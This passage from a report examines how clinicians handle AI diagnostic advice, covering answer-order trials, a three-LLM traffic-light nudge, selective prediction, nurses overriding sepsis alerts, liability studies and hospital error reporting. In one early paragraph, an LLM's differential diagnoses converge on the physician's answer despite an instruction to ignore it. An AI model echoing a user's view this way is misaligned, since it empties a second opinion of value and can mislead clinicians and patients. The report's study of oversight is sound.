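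Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the answer-first group had not followed the procedure, and some of them had pasted in the case without their own answers. Without them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. That would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who saw 20 such patients. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, so the extra time probably depends on the task.

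Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers moved toward the physician's. In the 29 cases they examined from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times when it was given them beforehand, but only once when it was not. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A second opinion is worth much less if it repeats the first, so the obvious remedy is for the software to store the physician's answer and withhold it from the LLM until the LLM has produced its own.

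### The cost of sticking to a first answer

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulations involving more than 300 medical professionals, including radiologists, orthopedic specialists and endoscopists. Everyone recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In most of the simulations, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

Accuracy rose by only two points according to the paper's abstract, or 3.5 in its pooled results. When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their own answer 72% of the time. This protected them well against wrong advice, since they kept a right answer several times as often as they gave it up. But they also kept a wrong answer about twice as often as they accepted the AI's correction, so under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance.

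Cabitza and colleagues also report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%, but their definition makes the result look worse than it is. A clinician who is right, sees the AI agree and stays equally confident does not count as relying on it appropriately. The AI contradicted people's first answers in 27% of cases, so someone who handled every disagreement perfectly could still get a low score.

These results imply that when advice contradicted the professionals' first answer, they switched about a third of the time if the advice was right and about a sixth of the time if it was wrong. At these rates, the earlier hypothetical clinician, who is right 75% of the time alone and uses an AI that is right 90% of the time, would be right about 81% of the time. At the original switching rates of 80% and 60%, the figure was 88.5%. Sticking to a first answer as often as these professionals did would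 be better only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time.

None of the professionals saw the AI's advice first, so the simulations can't show that answering first made them stubborn. The veterinary experiment did compare the two orders, and its results suggest the same effect. Making clinicians answer first therefore seems most useful with a weak or unproven AI, or where following wrong advice does far more harm than ignoring right advice. It may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in a written scenario made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

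### Asking doctors whether the AI is right

An earlier Japanese study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), tried to improve *trust calibration*. This means matching one's trust in an AI to its reliability. The study used AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. Twenty physicians had three minutes for each of 20 cases, and half of the AI's lists lacked the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list for each case.

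The question did not help. Physicians who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They said the correct diagnosis was on the list in 87 of 100 judgments when it was there, but noticed it was missing in only 36 of 100 when it was not. In signal detection terms, they could to some extent tell lists that contained the correct diagnosis from lists that did not (*d′* of about 0.77), but they leaned heavily toward accepting them (*c* of about −0.74).

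The study had only 20 physicians, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The question also gave the physicians no new information about whether the list was any good. For their next trial, Sakamoto and colleagues planned to tell physicians how accurate the AI was and to use a second AI to alert them when they trusted the first too much or too little. The Lahore team soon tested something similar.

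### A traffic light beside the advice

A nudge steers people by changing how they see a choice, without taking any option away. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, the Lahore researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice with or without a nudge. As in the team's earlier trial of flawed advice, physicians could open the advice or ignore it, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

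The nudge had two parts. At the top of the advice panel, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below that was a numerical rating of the advice on this patient, with a red, orange or green light. The trial's registration describes how the software produces the rating.

1. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate how confident they are in the recommendation.
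2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets, orange if it is at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 96%, 94% and 92% average 94%, so it is orange. One model's low rating can turn the light red, which is useful if that model has detected a real error.

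Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. Much of it probably came from better final diagnoses, because the scoring rules listed on the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026) give 18 points for the best diagnosis and at most one for any other item.

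If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, physicians gained about 15 points on those, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier trial. But the orange and green lights may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. That would also be useful, though it would mean the nudge did less to help them catch errors.

The study also cannot show which part of the nudge worked, because every physician in the nudge group saw both the accuracy figure and the light. The accuracy figure alone might have been enough, since a single sentence about an AI's error rate seemed to help the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment. The light alone might also have been enough. Or the two could have had opposite effects, with an impressive accuracy figure raising trust and a red light lowering it.

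A trial with four groups (no nudge, accuracy figure, light, both) would separate the effects of the figure and the light. A fifth group with randomly colored lights would show whether physicians benefited from the information in the color or just from a reminder to look again. This matters in practice because displaying an accuracy figure takes almost no resources, while the light needs three models to assess every recommendation.

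*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review, found that 19 of 24 nudges had improved the delivery of care. But many of them changed a default or made information easier to see, when the hospital already knew what it wanted clinicians to do. The traffic light is harder to get right because the software must first work out which advice is wrong.

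### When all three models make the same mistake

The light fails when all three models miss the same error. Suppose each model misses a fifth of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes were unrelated, less than 1% of wrong recommendations would get past all three, but if they always missed the same ones, 20% would. Physicians would then see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and might trust it more than if there had been no light.

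The real figure probably lies in between, but there are reasons to expect a good deal of overlap. LLMs are trained on much of the same text, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model giving the advice. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* quotes a researcher who says that models tend to treat authoritative wording as a sign of correctness. A confidently written mistake could therefore get high ratings from all three. Unfamiliar patients are another risk. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that an LLM could be as confident about a patient from a setting missing from its training data as about a textbook case.

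The trial probably made the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it had not made, which it might find fairly easily. Its own wrong diagnoses would be much harder for it to catch, and those are the errors that doctors will meet.

### An AI that withholds its doubtful predictions

With *selective prediction*, the AI withholds any prediction that is too uncertain or likely to be wrong, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that clinicians then behave differently from how they would with no AI, contrary to what developers often assume when they evaluate this approach.

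In the study, 259 clinicians worked through cases of acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the earlier experiment with 457 US clinicians. They did three cases without AI and six with it, deciding for each patient whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the cases with AI included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the marked ones.

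| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no AI. A patient with pneumonia, for example, might not get antibiotics. The five-point improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, because the researchers compared each group with the no-AI cases and did not compare the groups directly with each other.

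When the AI showed nothing for a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. They can't simply have forgotten the hidden condition, because they had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions still on display may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used clinical decision support and by two points among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and profession.

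A real system would probably do worse. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. An AI in a hospital could use only its own uncertainty estimates to decide what to withhold, so clinicians would still see errors made with high confidence.

### What a hospital could use now

The trials support some of these measures for limited purposes, and others remain proposals.

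| Measure | What trials support |
|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light together | Better diagnostic reasoning in one trial with vignettes |
| Accuracy figure or traffic light alone | No trial with clinicians, so still a proposal |
| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's advice | Less deference to the AI, but no clear gain in accuracy over seeing it first |
| LLM answers before seeing the clinician's diagnosis | No direct trial, so still a proposal |
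| AI withholds doubtful predictions | Less unnecessary treatment than with wrong advice, but more missed treatment than with no AI |
| Asking clinicians whether the AI is right | No benefit in one small study |

The accuracy figure and traffic light most deserve a trial on real wards. Doctors there would see the light hundreds of times, and much of the AI's good advice might come with an orange light, because green requires complete confidence from all three models. Doctors could easily stop noticing the orange light, as they do with other alerts that appear too often.

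The nudge trial also can't show that a better screen makes training unnecessary, because all 72 physicians had already been trained. A red light might help untrained doctors more than trained ones, since they would have had less reason to doubt the advice beforehand. Or they might see the light, reread a convincing recommendation and still not find what was wrong.

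## What happens to a nurse or doctor who disagrees with the machine?

A nurse who thinks an AI alert is wrong may need a doctor's approval before ignoring it. A doctor usually doesn't need approval, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that people blame doctors more for missing a diagnosis if an AI had caught it. Training and better screens may help clinicians notice an AI's mistake, but they don't remove the need for approval or the risk of blame.

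### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, she was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not taken account of the patient's leukemia. (Leukemia can make white blood cell counts abnormal without any infection, and an abnormal count is one of the usual signs of sepsis.)

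Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after a sepsis alert. She needed a physician's approval to override it and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, which could have exposed him to infection and added to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis.

UC Davis told the Journal that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said that a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that nurses would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care". In both accounts the nurse calls a doctor, but they differ on what happens to her if she is wrong. Beebe has worked at UC Davis for 17 years and represents the nurses' union there, so if even she thought she could be punished, the hospital's more relaxed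 policy was not doing much to reassure nurses.

The negative test is weak evidence about Beebe's judgment. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) identifies the software as the Epic Sepsis Model. If only 12% of its alerts are correct, as in the evaluation described earlier, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking at the patient would be right 88% of the time. Beebe's reason is better evidence, because it was a fact about this patient. But leukemia also weakens the immune system, so a doctor might reasonably have wanted the test anyway.

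Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to do what an alert called for. Hart was helping in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

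Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reports that the woman received a slow infusion of fluids instead. The hospital would not comment on the case but said it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

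Hart objected to the treatment the hospital had attached to the alert, not to the AI's prediction. The woman may well have had sepsis, since low blood pressure is one of its signs. A more accurate sepsis model would have triggered the same fluids.

### Having the right to override and being able to use it

UC Davis and St. Rose both say that human judgment comes first, which in principle gives nurses a right to override the software. That right is harder to use once a hospital attaches a protocol to an alert, because a nurse who disagrees with the software must also depart from her employer's written procedure. Rank matters too. Hart gave the person in charge a good reason, but the treatment changed only because of a doctor who happened to be within earshot.

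Disagreement also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told a nurses' union magazine that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts (Hwang, 2024, *Risky Business*). He has to call the attending physician, and then both of them write a report. Mitchell estimates that about half of the alerts are false. That would be a far better record than the Epic Sepsis Model's, and an hour may be well spent if it helps staff find a patient who is getting worse. But it also takes time away from patients whom nurses already know to be very sick. Kaiser says that its tools are rigorously tested and that care teams still make the decisions.

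Short staffing makes this worse and can also distort the software's results. Many hospitals use programs that estimate, from patients' charts, how much nursing each patient needs. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, argues that nurses on a short-staffed ward fall behind on their charts, so patients look less ill than they are and the program assigns too few nurses. A nurse who spots the error can object to the score, but objecting will not bring another nurse onto a night shift.

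At Keck Medicine of USC, in Los Angeles, nurses were preparing to picket over a program of this kind when managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care a patient needs. That is a clear formal right, but Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, told Hwang that it would now be up to them to enforce it, patient by patient.

None of these accounts describes a hospital punishing a nurse for an override, and nobody seems to have counted such cases. Fear of punishment may still matter. Clinicians warned the Journal that staff who are penalized for overriding AI will rely on it more, and National Nurses United has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

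Objecting to a whole product may work better than objecting to one alert at a time. In 2023 UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe found its alerts vague, and she says leaders treated nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says this was because nurses detected decline in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis gives a similar reason, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

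### How many nurses are in this position?

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. In workplaces that use software to score a patient's likely outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgment. In workplaces where devices record images or sounds to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessment.

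Healthcare Brew reported the first figure as 40% of all respondents, but it covers only nurses whose employers use such scores. A nurse who can't edit a score also may not have to act on it. A hospital could have a good reason to keep the software's original score on record, as long as the nurse can write her disagreement beside it and treat the patient accordingly.

In a separate survey of 1,042 nurses by the union, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Of those nurses, 17% could override the software, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About 160 nurses, or 16% of everyone surveyed, had therefore received advice they thought was bad for a patient and could not reject it on their own authority.

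These surveys record what nurses believed, and nobody checked whether the nurse or the software was right. The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care during the larger survey, and its members may be more critical of AI than other nurses. The figures are good evidence that some nurses feel unable to override AI, but weaker evidence of how many do.

### Is lack of training the main problem?

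Two surveys from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about how much lack of training matters. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, which reports the annual survey by the nursing website Nurse.org, presents training as a serious gap. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 521 frontline US nurses in February and March. Its report, *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, concludes that the main barrier is trust rather than lack of training.

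| | Nurse.org | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who use AI | 25% had used it at work in the past 30 days | 77% use it at least a little |
| Training | 60% of those with AI at work said their employer's training was inadequate | 22% named lack of knowledge as a top concern, down from 36% in 2024 |
| Trust | 22% trust AI tools to support safe patient care | 33% named the accuracy of AI's output as a concern |

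The two results can both be true because the questions were different. Nurse.org asked whether employers had provided adequate training. McKinsey asked what concerned nurses about AI, and a nurse can think her training was poor and still worry more about whether the software is accurate. The samples also differed, since one survey found three times as much AI use as the other. Nurse.org's article does not state how many nurses answered.

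McKinsey's ranking of nurses' concerns is also unclear. Lack of knowledge came sixth with 22%, but lack of human interaction came second with only 18%. The two figures must measure different things, perhaps a nurse's top three concerns in one case and her single biggest concern in the other. In McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, 39% of nurses said more training would ease their concerns. A larger share, 54%, chose evidence that AI improves quality and safety, but training still seems to matter to many nurses.

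Neither survey included a question on whether training would help nurses catch or override an AI's mistakes. Training would not have helped Beebe and Hart much, because both already thought they had found a problem. A say in which tools the hospital buys might have helped them more, but only 19% of nurses in the Nurse.org survey thought nurses had meaningful input. In the McKinsey survey, 38% said nurse input into the design of AI tools would ease their concerns.

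In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) focus more on power than on training. They listed the AI tools nurses meet at work, using focus groups, workshops, and industry and news sources, and then examined three tools for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible when one makes an error.

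Wells and Park's report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses, who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling software. Her story shows the kind of thing that happens, but not how often. On responsibility for errors, the report cites the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article, so it adds little independent evidence.

Epic, which makes the sepsis software, replies that studies in clinical settings have found its model improved outcomes. It also says its second version performs better, and the independent tests described earlier support that.

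### Blame for following, blame for refusing

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgical society, raises the questions of whether a surgeon is negligent if a patient is injured after the surgeon follows an AI's flawed recommendation, and whether a surgeon is negligent for ignoring a recommendation that was better than their own plan. A clinician could be blamed either way, and has to choose before knowing whether the advice is sound.

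A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable, as the clinician of record, for following wrong AI advice, but could find no answer in Jordanian law on whether the hospital or the software company would also be liable. The psychiatrist compared making such decisions to "standing on sand".

English law covers disagreement with AI in general terms. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the ordinary Bolam test still applies. Under that test, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. In principle, this could protect both a doctor who follows the AI and one who rejects it, but doctors have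 had little time to develop an accepted practice for disagreeing with software. NHS trusts also keep their own duty of care when they use AI.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, still thinks that clinicians are unfairly exposed to liability. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the society's concern is that UK law doesn't clearly treat AI systems as products. A patient harmed by a defective system may therefore find it hard to use product liability law against the developer, which leaves the clinician to face the claim.

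*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Hospitals often give nurses and doctors much the same assurance, that the final decision is theirs, but in this case that principle protected the company. Future cases may turn out differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. The American Medical Association is lobbying for laws to shield doctors from liability.

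### What mock jurors decided

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

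*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had rejected its finding, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Participants who were told how often the AI made errors also blamed the radiologist less for rejecting its advice.

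A radiologist who thinks that a spot marked by the AI is harmless still has a legal reason to order another scan. If the AI was wrong, the patient has had an unnecessary test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. But if she dismisses the mark and the AI was right, the patient's lawyer can show the mark to a jury. The incentive is worse when the AI marks nothing. Missing a cancer that the AI also missed is easier to defend, so she has less legal reason to search unmarked images, the kind on which the NHS mammogram readers made mistakes.

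People also judge a radiologist's mistake differently depending on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's error and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions of the case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when they had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

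This is a better argument for having clinicians give their own answer before they see the AI's than most of the accuracy results are. It isn't clear, though, whether participants valued the independent first reading or just that the radiologist had looked twice. Reading every scan twice would also be expensive.

A written record of the first reading might help a doctor in court, but some doctors fear it could hurt them. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. Teaching methods such as SEED have clinicians write down their reasons for these decisions.

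A larger experiment was about treatment rather than diagnosis. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a case of ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The German physicians took the role of medical experts, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

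The effect of the AI is easiest to see by comparing doctors who gave the same dose.

| Who judged, and the dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
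| German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |

US adults gave ratings 0.42 points more favorable when the AI agreed with the doctor, whichever dose the doctor gave. The difference was largest among German physicians judging the nonstandard dose. Two of the six differences could be due to chance (those for German adults judging the nonstandard dose and German physicians judging the standard one), but all six are in the same direction.

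Doctors who resist strange advice can take some comfort from these results. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. The clear penalty was for rejecting the AI's advice to give standard care. Even then, average ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so most of these doctors might have won their cases.

The experiments suggest that physicians face more legal risk when they reject AI advice than when they follow it. But participants read short summaries and knew that the patient had come to harm. Real juries don't see the overrides that save patients, because those don't lead to lawsuits. The experiments were also all about physicians. A nurse in Hart's position might be judged more harshly if the patient had died, because he would have rejected the hospital's protocol and his supervisor's instruction as well as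 the alert.

### The first complaints to UK regulators

Complaints about clinicians' use of AI have begun to reach the regulators that can discipline them. Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarizing an investigation by the Health Service Journal, reports that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the eight from 2025 at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The regulator of nurses and midwives had received five referrals by July, one of which had led to a full investigation.

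The GMC tells doctors they are responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. The complaint figures can't show whether it is riskier to follow AI advice or to reject it, because "inappropriate use" could mean anything from trusting a wrong diagnosis to pasting a patient's records into a chatbot. They probably also miss cases where a doctor ignored a correct AI warning, since the patient would likely complain about a missed diagnosis and nobody would count that as a complaint about AI.

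## How can a hospital make it normal to question automated advice?

Hospitals have spent decades teaching junior staff to challenge senior ones, and most proposals for getting staff to question AI build on that work. Changes based on it include giving nurses someone to call and telling them what happened to their reports. But no one has tested whether what gets staff to question a surgeon also gets them to question software, and encouraging clinicians to speak up can't help if they haven't noticed that the advice is wrong.

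### Learning to challenge a surgeon

Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can question or report a problem without punishment. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, came to the idea partly through a result she described in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected hospital units with better teamwork to have fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to staff on those units being more willing to report mistakes. Counts of reported AI errors will be hard to interpret for the same reason, since a ward with no reports may have excellent software or staff who are afraid to report its errors.

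Much of the training in speaking up comes from aviation. Investigators found that in several airline crashes in the 1970s, a junior crew member had seen the danger but had not been insistent enough with the captain. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and crews to make them. TeamSTEPPS, a program that AHRQ and the US Department of Defense released in 2006, teaches similar methods in hospitals. Under its "two-challenge rule", someone whose concern gets no response raises it again, and goes to a more senior person if that fails too. Staff also learn increasingly forceful wording, from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue".

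Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, could have used those phrases. A charge nurse with the same training would have recognized the last one as a signal to stop and get a physician.

A short course may not be enough to make people speak up. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to attend a workshop either before or after a simulated operation that gave them several reasons to object. Those who had already attended were no more likely to speak up.

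The evidence on whether patients benefit is mixed. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet done so. But the study did not assign hospitals at random, and the program also introduced briefings and checklists, which could account for much of the difference.

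*Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery* (Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues, 2007), a randomized trial in 15 maternity units, was less encouraging. In trained units, 8.3% of deliveries had an adverse outcome, compared with 7.2% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained teams started emergency cesareans about 12 minutes sooner. *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) pooled 129 studies of team training in health care and found benefits for both staff and patients, though many of the studies only compared results before and after the training. Team training may well help patients, but there is little evidence that it does so by getting people to speak up.

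### How software differs from a surgeon

A nurse who rejects an alert usually has to deal with people as well as software, and people such as surgeons could be harder to contradict because they have rank and can take offense. Hart argued with his charge nurse, and Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, believed she needed a doctor's approval. Training designed for the operating room should carry over fairly well to those conversations.

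The two-challenge rule is less suited to a clinician working alone with software. A surgeon who is asked "have you seen the dialysis catheter?" can look at it and change the plan, but a sepsis score stays the same however often a nurse objects. The rule is therefore useless unless the nurse can take the objection to a person.

The bigger limitation is that clinicians must doubt the advice before they will speak up. The NHS mammogram readers in the earlier experiment had no superior to offend and still missed most of the cancers that the AI had not marked, so psychological safety would have done little for them. It should be more useful to a junior doctor who suspects that the software is wrong but goes along with it.

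A hospital that praises every objection to AI could lead staff to rely on it too little. Staff need to be as free to ask why a colleague dismissed an alert as they are to question the alert itself.

### A call at two in the morning

With better arrangements, when the sepsis alert appeared for her leukemia patient, Beebe could have seen on the screen who was responsible for the tool and which doctor to call about the patient.

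The person who investigates problems with an AI tool and the person who makes urgent decisions about patients may need to be different people. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes how Duke's hospitals give each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Even a tool bought from a vendor needs someone inside the hospital who understands the technology, and some hospitals choose a member of the IT staff. That person can investigate why the software keeps flagging leukemia patients, but can't decide at two in the morning whether a particular patient needs antibiotics.

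Beebe should also be able to override the alert without permission. With sepsis, a delay can kill, so a sensible rule might let her skip the automatic blood draw only if she examines the patient promptly and tells the doctor what she decided. The doctor can still disagree, but Beebe's decision stands until the doctor has time to review it. If she needed approval first, the software's recommendation would stay in force while the doctor was busy.

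She then records her reason, perhaps by choosing "explained by known condition" and typing "leukemia". Her note helps the next nurse, and from thirty like it the hospital could learn that the tool does badly on its cancer ward. But if the software requires a reason only for rejecting advice, accepting it becomes the quicker choice. Requiring a reason every time would remove that bias but add a lot of typing. The hospital could compromise by asking for reasons for all overrides and a random sample of acceptances.

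### Why AI errors go unreported

Patients and their families often notice ordinary medical errors early, but they seldom know that AI was involved in their care. Joyce and colleagues point out that staff may not know either, and that a software update can change the risks without anyone on the ward noticing. People may therefore report an event but blame something else, or not report it at all.

Duke added an AI flag to the form its staff already used for safety events, so nobody has to learn a separate system. When someone ticks it, an AI clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's two owners join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the potential for harm, even when someone prevented the harm. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as an alert that disrupts a nurse's work, go into another database. Leaders see counts of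 problems by tool and location.

The flag works only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. That is one reason to keep a searchable list of every AI tool in the hospital, as Joyce and colleagues recommend. They also suggest a thumbs-down button for output that merely looks strange. A busy nurse is much more likely to press a button than to fill in a form, although investigators can learn little from a thumbs-down without a reason.

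Blame-free reporting means that the hospital treats a report, including one about the reporter's own mistake, as information and not as grounds for discipline. The hospital can still act on misuse, and Joyce and colleagues would have it retrain people who misuse a tool and withdraw access for serious misuse. It also needs to tell reporters what came of their reports, or they might reasonably decide that the form is a waste of time. If Beebe learned that the vendor had adjusted the software for leukemia, or that her patient did turn out to have an infection, she would be better prepared for the next alert.

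Hospitals also need a plan for working without the tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much error should lead to a pause and what staff will do during it. Otherwise, even a manager who believes the nurses' reports may feel unable to switch the software off.

These measures are sensible, but the white paper does not show that the flag led staff to catch more errors or that patients did better. It draws on a workshop and conversations with people in the field, and one of its authors works in Duke's AI governance program.

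### What a low override rate can hide

A hospital that records overrides will be tempted to treat the override rate as a score. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 AI recommendations in a year, and staff on each override 50.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 950 | 750 |
| Recommendations that were wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 10 |
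| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 210 |

Both wards have an override rate of 5%. Ward A has a good tool and alert staff, who caught 80% of its mistakes, while Ward B has a poor tool and passive staff, who caught 16%. Reviewing the overrides wouldn't reveal the difference, because on each ward 40 of the 50 were justified.

The hospital has to check the advice that staff accepted. If reviewers checked 100 accepted recommendations on each ward, they would find about one mistake on Ward A and 22 on Ward B. Checking takes work because someone has to establish what was really wrong with each patient, and that person should not see what the AI recommended. But a sample of 100 would be more than enough to tell the two wards apart.

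A low override rate that starts as a good sign can also become a bad one if staff slip into the complacency AHRQ describes. If an update later made Ward A's software worse, the override rate might hardly change.

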